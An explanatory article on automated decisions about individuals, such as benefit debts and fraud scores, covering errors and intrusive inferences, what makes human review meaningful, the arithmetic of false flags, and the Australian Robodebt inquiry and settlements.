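# Automated decisions about individuals without human review: errors, intrusive inferences and the right to a human check

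## Automated decisions, inferences and human review explained

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces from data, such as a debt notice, a refused loan, a closed account or a stopped benefit payment. Governments and companies use automated decisions because software is quick and applies the same criteria to everyone. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists both advantages in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?*, updated in March 2026. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, had deployed 58 automations, which had handled 44.46 million claims in total. The barristers' magazine Counsel, which reported the figures, adds that "automation" can mean any technology that takes over work a person used to do, so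 some of the 58 may not make decisions.

A decision is solely automated when no person plays a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. Human review means a person examines the software's output, either before it takes effect or after the affected person objects. An inference is a conclusion about a person that they never supplied and that software derives from other data. It may be right or wrong.

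### One claim, from form to appeal

Ruth, an invented claimant, works part-time in a café and receives housing benefit. Her claim goes through five stages, and a person could step in at any of them.

The agency first collects data. Ruth reports her wages every month, and the tax office sends the agency the figures her employer filed. A clerk could ask Ruth or the café about an odd entry.

The software may then match records, comparing Ruth's figures with the tax office's and finding that they differ for March because the café filed two months' wages at once. Or it may use details such as how often she has moved house to compute a risk score, a number estimating how likely she is to have claimed money she wasn't entitled to. A caseworker who read the two wage records side by side would probably notice that the café had filed two months' wages together.

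The system then applies a threshold. The agency decided long ago to act on any gap of more than £200 or any score above 80, and Ruth's gap is £640. Her file can now go to a caseworker or straight to a penalty. The DWP's Advances Model scores new requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, and staff review those that score above its threshold, according to Counsel.

Ruth then gets a letter demanding repayment, and her next payment is smaller. A person could spare her this harm only by intervening before the letter goes out.

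Ruth may then object and send in her payslips. A reviewer compares them with the tax record, and the agency cancels the debt, but by then she may have missed a rent payment. She may also never object, because people do not always know that an automated decision concerns them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes this point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

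A caseworker's signature on the letter would not show whether a person or the software made the decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, describes how software can recommend an outcome, prepare a preliminary assessment, or automate part of the fact-finding, for example by data matching, without making the decision itself. If the software has already established that Ruth under-reported her wages, the caseworker has little left to decide.

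### Rules, matches, scores and language models

The software in Ruth's case could work in very different ways. A fixed rule applies a formula that people wrote in advance, such as one in legislation that sets a rate of payment. Data matching compares records from two or more sources and picks out people whose entries conflict. A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past cases. The DWP trained its Advances Model on earlier fraudulent claims, and another of its tools scores every housing benefit recipient to give local authorities a list of people to review.

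The newest tools are language models, which learn from large bodies of text to read and write prose. Michigan uses a case reader that runs on Google's Vertex AI platform in handling food aid under the federal SNAP programme, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Nevada is rolling out a Google-run AI tool for appeals against unemployment benefit decisions, after disappointing accuracy rates delayed it, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The Nevada tool brings software into the stage where a claimant might hope to reach a person.

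Even simple automated systems, with no machine learning, can do serious harm. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation into automatic decisions that cancelled Australian job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances. According to *Automation*, the International Ombudsman Institute's notice about the investigation, the law had changed but the system had not. A caseworker who misremembers a rule gets only her own cases wrong, but a program with the same mistake gets every such case wrong until somebody notices.

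The UK GDPR is the version of the General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, part of the same draft guidance, a system that only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. On that reading, some very simple systems may fall outside the rules on automated decisions, however much harm they do.

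### Wrong data, wrong inferences and intrusive ones

Ruth's debt came from wrong data. A record can be false or out of date, belong to another person with the same name, or mean something different in the system that receives it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies to agree early on what words like "income" and "spouse" mean in each of the databases they connect. The remedy is to correct the record, but somebody has to find the mistake first.

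A wrong inference from correct data is harder to deal with. Suppose every entry in Ruth's file is true, but the model gives her a high fraud score because she has moved house twice in a year and many past fraudsters had also moved often. She has done nothing wrong and has no entry to correct. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the ICO describes many such outputs as a "statistically informed guess" and asks organisations to label them that way in their records, so that nobody later takes them for facts. A better model makes fewer wrong guesses but still makes some, because what is true of most people in a group may not be true of every member.

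A correct inference can also do harm. The software might work out from Ruth's card payments that she is pregnant when she has told nobody. In an example from the ICO, an insurer analyses drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", and sets their premiums accordingly. Even if the sorting were accurate, few drivers would expect their insurer to use their posts this way. Greater accuracy makes the intrusion worse. Australian privacy law takes some account of this by treating an inference about a person as personal information whether or not it is accurate, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains.

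Human review helps with some of these problems more than others. A reviewer who has Ruth's payslips can correct the wage record. A reviewer looking at a wrong score needs some independent information about her to compare it with. In the case of the pregnancy, review only means that one more person knows about it.

A false positive occurs when software flags somebody who does not have the feature it looks for. Ruth's case is one, whether the café's filing or her changes of address caused the flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the feature, so if nine out of ten flagged claimants committed fraud, precision is 90%. The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the feature, and it can make a headline accuracy figure worthless. The ICO gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the messages are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate,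 but it blocks every genuine message. Similarly, if one claimant in a hundred commits fraud, software that flags nobody is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. When the base rate is low, a seemingly accurate system can also flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

### What counts as review

Review before the consequence takes two forms, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the output needs somebody's approval, and a switch if it takes effect unless somebody vetoes it. If the caseworker who handles Ruth's file is ill on Friday, the debt letter waits until Monday under a gate but goes out under a switch. Only the gate is a human in the loop in the strict sense, which requires a person to act before the output takes effect.

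An affected person can trigger a review by objecting to a decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human intervention" only for this kind of review, and "human involvement" for what people do before the decision. The review has a weakness, since it reaches only those who object, but it can also help identify problems with the system. The ICO writes that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system itself may have a fault.

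A periodic audit looks at the system as a whole, usually through a sample of past decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, suggests a defined sampling rate, such as 10%, and a mix of favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An audit can reveal a pattern that no reviewer of single files would see, such as a hundred cafés with the same filing error. But, as Baum and Laux point out, it corrects only how the system will behave in future. Ruth gets nothing back unless the agency also reopens old cases. The ICO also does not count spot checks as meaningful human involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

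In nominal review, a person formally approves outputs without the time, information or authority to change them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. By Baum and Laux's definition, that click is still a gate, because the candidate isn't rejected without it. A flowchart that includes a human step is therefore poor evidence that anyone considered the case. The EDPS uses "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wagner, for decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendation. It also gives an example of missing authority, in which the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers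 had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A reviewer with time and authority may still accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) treats it as a critical problem in health care, law and public administration. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias leads people to follow a system's bad advice and to miss problems it fails to flag. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

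Regulators have become fairly specific about what real human review requires. The ICO wants a trained person who considers the relevant data and can change the outcome before it reaches anyone. The EDPS adds that reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift and the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. It also says that a system should not be in use at all if it needs frequent human correction to avoid harm.

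### The evidence and its blind spots

Several kinds of evidence show how automated decisions, inferences and human review work in practice, and each has limits. Arithmetic and philosophical argument show what follows from given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for a real agency. Inquiries and audits provide the most detail about a single system, because investigators can often demand documents and question staff, but many begin only after complaints have accumulated. Courts and regulators decide whether one organisation broke the law, which doesn't show how common the practice is. Statutes set out what organisations must do but show very little about what they actually do. Surveys are limited to what respondents know, so someone who never learned that software cut her payment cannot report it.

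Experiments can isolate a cause, but their conditions are artificial. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it; some had to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing tasks in their own field. This suggests that experiments on online workers overstate the bias among professionals. That is uncertain, because a caseworker with a quota may resemble a hurried online worker more than an expert who has time to think.

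Operating records show daily practice most directly. The main figures are the override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change, and the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal. Both are ambiguous. If reviewers change 1% of outputs, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading the files. A high reversal rate may mean that the system is bad, or that only people with strong cases appeal.

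Case reports have a selection problem. Journalists, lawyers and auditors write up a system because it went wrong, and many failures may never be recorded. The appendix of *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of the system and report it, and a database must then pick up the report. If half of the remaining failures were lost at each of these four steps, one in sixteen would end up on record. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker with money is much more likely to be recorded than Ruth's £640. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies on media reports, almost all of them in English, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that it is neither a full nor a representative record of harms.

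Documented cases can show that an automated system failed and, in the better investigations, how it failed, but they cannot show how often automation fails. They leave out both the correct decisions and the failures that nobody noticed, so the true failure rate could be lower or higher than they suggest. Calculating that rate requires the total number of decisions, and the most direct way to get it, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), is audit data from the organisations that run the systems. Outsiders often know little more about automated benefits systems than that they exist. By September 2025, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded nine automated tools in UK welfare administration but could find only minimal public information about six of them, according to Counsel.

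## The arithmetic of wrongful flags and the arguments for a human decision

As an invented example, suppose Ruth's agency pays 100,000 claimants and 2% of them are committing fraud. Its software catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

The software flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claimants, including Ruth. Its precision, the share of its 6,500 flags that are right, is about 25%. If every flag produced a debt letter, about three in four letters would go to innocent people, even though the software sorts 94.7% of all claimants correctly.

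The 5% is the chance that an honest claimant gets a flag. It is easy to confuse this with the chance that a flagged claimant is honest, which is much higher, at 75%, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to one. If 20% of claimants were committing fraud, the same software would have a precision of 80%. An agency could also mislead itself by testing the software on a sample of old files in which half were known frauds, because precision would then come out at 94%.

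The agency could raise its threshold, which would flag fewer honest claimants but miss more fraudsters. Choosing the threshold is a question of values rather than fact, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in the criminal courts.

### Adding a reviewer

Now a caseworker checks every flag before a letter goes out. She clears 60% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, which spares 2,940 honest people and lets 160 fraudsters go. The agency then accuses 1,440 fraudsters and 1,960 innocent people, so precision rises to about 42%. Although she has overturned nearly half of the software's flags, most of the people who receive a letter are still innocent. To find fraud more likely than not, a court would need further evidence against the average person on her list.

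| Arrangement | Fraudsters accused | Innocent people accused | Precision | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 0 |
| Reviewer who clears 60% of false and 10% of true flags, at 30 minutes a case | 1,440 | 1,960 | 42% | 3,250 |
| Reviewer who clears nobody, at 10 seconds a case | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 18 |
| Reviewer who clears 40% of flags at random, at 10 seconds a case | 960 | 2,940 | 25% | 18 |

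A reviewer who clears nobody adds a person's name to each file but leaves every accusation in place. One who clears flags at random reduces the number of innocent people accused, but she clears fraudsters at the same rate, so precision stays at 25%. Precision improves only if she clears false flags at a higher rate than true ones. The reviewer in the example keeps 90% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds that an accused person is guilty by 2.25. To reach 90% precision while still keeping 90% of the true flags, she would have to clear nearly 97% of the false ones.

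Better software could protect honest claimants as much as a human reviewer could. If the agency used no reviewer but cut its false-flag rate from 5% to 2% and still caught 80% of the fraudsters, it would accuse 1,960 innocent people. Such an improvement may not be possible, though, and a reviewer could still check the remaining flags.

Reviewing all 6,500 files for 30 minutes each takes 3,250 hours, about a year's work for two full-time staff. At 10 seconds each, one person can finish in under three days, but has only enough time to read a name and a score and click a button, and hardly enough to open a payslip.

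Real checks can be fairly quick. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) cites a US state whose experienced caseworkers checked food aid cases before payment. Checking only income took them under 5 minutes a case, and checking more of the file took about 7.5 minutes. At those speeds, Ruth's agency would need roughly 540 hours for the income checks or 810 hours for the fuller ones.

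Review also costs less when the software points to a particular problem. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, a reviewer spends 10 minutes searching one part of a file, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. If an AI tool has flagged a specific discrepancy, the reviewer needs 5 minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error. Reviews guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as reviews guided by both scores and flags. The times and success rates are assumptions, so the factor of seven is only as reliable as they are. Still, Ruth's caseworker would surely work faster if told that the wages for March differ than if given only a score of 83.

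A review of a file cannot find information that left no trace in it. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI tool cannot detect income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. Evidence in a claimant's favour can also be missing. If Ruth's payslips are in a kitchen drawer, a reviewer has to ask her for them, and spending half an hour alone with the file may not help.

### How software errors differ from clerks' errors

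The calculation so far treats each false flag as independent of the others. But suppose 2,000 of the 4,900 arose because employers, like Ruth's café, filed two months' wages at once. A reviewer who recognises the pattern clears all 2,000, and one who doesn't may clear none. Since reviewers in one office usually share a manual and a trainer, they may well all miss it. So even if reviewers clear 60% of false flags on average, there can be a large group of people whom nobody clears.

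*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, describes software that Colorado launched in September 2004 to decide claims for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law, and the state took about two years to correct it. The software made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year after it.

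Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the Colorado software's decisions throughout. Citron attributes much of the failure of such review to automation bias. That bias probably contributed, but she also reports that staff entered fictitious data to get round the software's errors, and that officials published nearly 6,000 pages of workarounds. So the staff had noticed at least some of the faults but had no power to correct them, and more vigilance would not have changed that.

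One advantage of repetition is that a single repair helps everyone the fault would have affected. Citron argues that American courts are badly placed to take this into account. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they decide how much of a hearing somebody is owed by weighing that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including the cost of the extra procedure. A court that looks at one case at a time therefore counts the whole cost but only a small part of the benefit. If an expert charges £20,000 to examine a benefits program, no court would order the work for the sake of Ruth's £640. But if the same fault affects 2,000 people, the cost is £10 each, and future claimants benefit at almost no extra cost.

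Automation also tends to shift the burden of proof. Normally a creditor has to show that the other person owes the money. An agency may instead treat a data match as sufficient proof and leave the person to disprove it, as Australia did in its Robodebt scheme. Citron describes a case in which the Federal Parent Locator Service, which matches US records to find parents who owe child support, identified the wrong man for a debt of $206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office of the mistake. Other people learned of their supposed debts only after the state had begun taking money from their wages.

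A claim that nobody has explained is difficult to disprove. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. Travellers stopped at American airports because of the "No Fly" list of suspected terrorists couldn't find out whether they were on it. One airline pilot testified that officials had detained him about 80 times in a year.

In the worked example, this burden falls mostly on honest people, who make up three-quarters of those flagged. If each of these 4,900 people spent five hours finding documents and writing letters, they would lose 24,500 hours in total. That is more than seven times the time the agency would spend on thorough review, but none of it appears in the agency's accounts.

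### Arguments for a human decision

Citron's argument for human decisions starts from due process, the American constitutional requirement that the government give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important. She doesn't want a person in every decision, and she distinguishes rules from standards. A program can apply a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, but a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires somebody to judge what was reasonable in the circumstances. She thinks agencies should not automate standards, including any policy that lets people plead circumstances no programmer could anticipate.

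Citron largely accepts the objection that discretion allows prejudiced decisions. She grants that a prejudiced official would harm one group more consistently than a programming mistake, which tends to help some people and hurt others. She proposes structuring the discretion with software that lists the factors an official should consider and requires the official to enter reasons and the weight given to each factor. This would leave a record for someone else to examine, but a determined official could still enter respectable reasons for a prejudiced decision.

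Citron also does not think that adding a person is enough. She sees "little meaningful difference" between a fully automated system and one whose outputs staff approve. Most of her remedies apply to the system itself, including a log of the facts and rules behind each decision, publication of the source code, and tests on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts. She would also require hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer. A log showing that the March figure covered two months' wages would help Ruth more than a caseworker's approval.

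In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice. He uses the term to mean assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A statistical score generalises from past cases by design. A better model might compare Ruth with claimants who resemble her more closely, but its score would still depend on what other people did.

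Caseworkers generalise too, and one who has learned to distrust people who move house often is doing roughly what the model does. This objection has force because a human decision can fall short of individual justice just as a score does.

Binns's argument is therefore about what a person can do, and an agency that relies on it has to give its reviewers time to do it. He also acknowledges that people may not receive such judgment evenly. In the worked example, two claimants with the same odd wage entry could get different results from different reviewers.

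A more practical argument is that people notice things the data leave out. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

How often this happens depends on the reviewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a judge may see relevant facts that a risk tool lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that irrelevant things, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness, can also sway her. They describe a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could override a risk tool's recommendations. Some judges did better than the tool, and they were less likely to release defendants whose case reports described aggravating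 circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicted little. Extra information helped the judges who could tell what mattered, but the sample is too small to show how common such judges are.

### Arguments against relying on one

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot provide this oversight, a claim based largely on controlled experiments and studies of courts and police. Second, by assuming that they can, the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to use.

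Green argues convincingly that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to overturn it often, they should improve it or stop using it. Some guidance instead treats frequent overrides as a sign that review is meaningful. Ruth's agency would have trouble defending software that is wrong about three-quarters of the people it flags. It could much more easily announce that a caseworker checks every case, which would be true even if each check took 10 seconds.

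The reply is that an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. The reviewer in the example saves 2,940 people from a wrongful accusation, and abolishing her job would not improve the software. Green agrees that governments shouldn't simply remove human oversight. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. The proposal addresses the false reassurance, but it depends on voters or councillors paying attention to precision rates.

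Human oversight can also put the blame in the wrong place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to a failing machine absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Green, who cites her work, gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

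The officers could have investigated more carefully, as Green accepts, and a reviewer who is never held responsible for mistakes may have little reason to look closely. But blame should depend on how much control a person had. A caseworker who has half an hour and the power to cancel a debt can fairly be blamed for ignoring a payslip. If she has 10 seconds, the manager who set that pace is more responsible than she is.

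Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one and finds that none justifies it: greater accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to society. People also design and build every automated system, so the dispute is about when they get involved. Huq would still keep machines away from ethical judgments and from cases where there is nothing suitable to predict. Elsewhere he prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality.

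Preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment. The city then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Calibration, however, is a property of groups. A score is well calibrated if about 25% of the people it gives a 25% chance of fraud are committing fraud. The software in the worked example could meet that test perfectly by attaching "25%" to each of its 6,500 flags, and 4,900 of them would still be false. The agency could use a calibrated score to judge how unsure to be about Ruth, but somebody would still have to find out whether she had done anything wrong. Huq's broader right might require the agency to find that out as a matter of due process. If so, his position is closer to a right to human review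 than it first appears.

### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple formulas generally predicted at least as well as clinicians, and William Grove and colleagues largely supported this in a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies. If a formula predicts better than the person checking it, that person's corrections may make the results worse. Green makes the related point that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to outperform staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

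Bail decisions provide some of the best modern evidence, because American judges in many places have to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

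Other results favour the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review, found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk tool, made more errors than judges and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them.

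The disagreement arises partly because the comparison is difficult. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, so researchers must estimate it. Judges may also have aims other than prediction, such as punishment at sentencing. The algorithm in the 2018 study was also more advanced than those most courts use. A common measure of predictive power runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report scores of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools in use. Software that caught 80% of fraudsters while flagging 5% of honest people would score at least 0.87, so the worked example assumes better predictions than those tools make.

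The record of statistical prediction is a good reason to let a formula choose which files to examine first, but a much weaker reason to let one decide that Ruth owes £640. Neither a judge nor a formula can look up whether a defendant will miss a court date, so both have to predict it. Ruth's payslips, however, record what the café paid her in March. A caseworker who asks for them has evidence the software never had, so she doesn't need to be better than it at prediction.

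## Inquiries into automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Until 2015, staff at Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, reviewed possible overpayments individually before deciding whether to raise a debt. The department compared the income claimants had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the claimant and, if the gap remained unexplained, required the employer to provide more specific pay records.

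The Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, removed most of this work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lists five changes from the old practice. The most important was that DHS treated the tax office's figures as enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed them.

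### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that someone who earns little in one fortnight gets help in that fortnight. Employers reported income to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. The software estimated fortnightly earnings through income averaging, dividing the reported total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

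Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully declaring no earnings. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when he had no work.

For example, suppose a hypothetical benefit pays A$700 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight he would be entitled to only A$300, so the software calculates that he was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. Robodebt's 10% penalty brings the bill to A$5,720, although he owes nothing.

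Every record in this example is true, but the inference that he earned his money steadily is wrong. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to earn steadily. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, adds that averaging works particularly badly for students because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

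DHS had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the claimant agreed that the result matched their real earnings. In 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff did the work that software later did, including raising debts from the tax office's figures when a claimant did not reply. The warehouse worker would have been no better off if a person had divided the A$26,000 by 26. The old checks protected people because officers asked employers for evidence, which staff had already stopped doing in the manual version.

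### Disproving a debt

Under Robodebt, DHS sent claimants an income figure and told them to go online and explain it. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to make people use the website. Some letters concerned earnings from five years before, although DHS's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. Some claimants could not get records from former employers that had closed, and others did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. British parents faced a similar demand in 2025, when the tax authority stopped child benefit because of incomplete travel records.

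In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. DHS was writing to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check, and it averaged the income of anyone who did not respond. People who did respond could also have their income averaged. The website asked them to confirm their employer's name and the total they had earned. The warehouse worker would have confirmed the A$26,000, since it was correct, and the software would then have averaged it and billed him. According to DHS's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

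The system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because two versions of an employer's name did not match. The debt notices did not explain the sums, so a claimant could not tell which of these errors had occurred.

The scale was also new. DHS planned to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, during which staff had reviewed about 60,000 files. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Because the reviewed files contained debts, officials reasoned that hundreds of thousands of others must too. But the Royal Commission points out that a gap between two records need not mean an overpayment, and that officers had probably already found most of the money by starting with the worst files. In the terms of the earlier worked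 example, DHS was extending its search to people with a lower base rate of real debt while weakening the check on each of them.

### The warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with a law that referred to actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 DHS passed this advice on to two ministers in a written brief and told them that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the brief. By 3 March the version of the plan prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme, which was supposed to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving over five years.

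By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Royal Commission thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, DSS obtained advice from one of its own lawyers that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no legislation or court decision. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, asked for the earlier advice, DSS officials gave it to him but wrongly told him that DHS had since changed the process to meet their concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

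Claimants could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they could work out what had happened to them. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average alone cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human review after an objection therefore caught the error repeatedly, but DHS applied the rulings only to those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not easily learn of them.

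In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the government a draft opinion that the law did not permit this use of averaging. The government did not act on the opinion or ask the firm to finalise it.

### Amato and Prygodicz

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, DHS used other evidence to recalculate the woman's debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging.

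The second claimant was Deanna Amato. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* describes how Centrelink had spread her income for the 2012 financial year across 26 fortnights, added the 10% penalty and taken her tax refund. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government conceded two months later. With both sides' agreement, the court declared that the decision-maker had no "probative material" to show that Amato had earned her income evenly. In submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the government also admits that it had disregarded the most relevant evidence it held before demanding the money.

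On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on the tax office's figures. The same day, a group of claimants began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*. In 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly kept, and the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It settled the rest of the case on the day the trial was due to start.

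Justice Bernard Murphy approved a payment of A$112 million in June 2021. According to InDaily's *Judge blasts ‘shameful’ Centrelink robodebt, approves $1.2b settlement* (2021), he called the robodebt scheme a "shameful chapter" but was not convinced that the government had known it was unlawful. He thought one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. Two class members then sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official acts knowing, or not caring, that the act is unlawful and will cause harm. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025. Beach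 (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new terms on 23 June 2026.

### The money

According to Justice Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The average claim was just over A$4,000 per person. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion in debts and A$746 million in refunds.

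The 2026 settlement totals A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal costs and administration. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That roughly equals the cancelled and refunded debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to.

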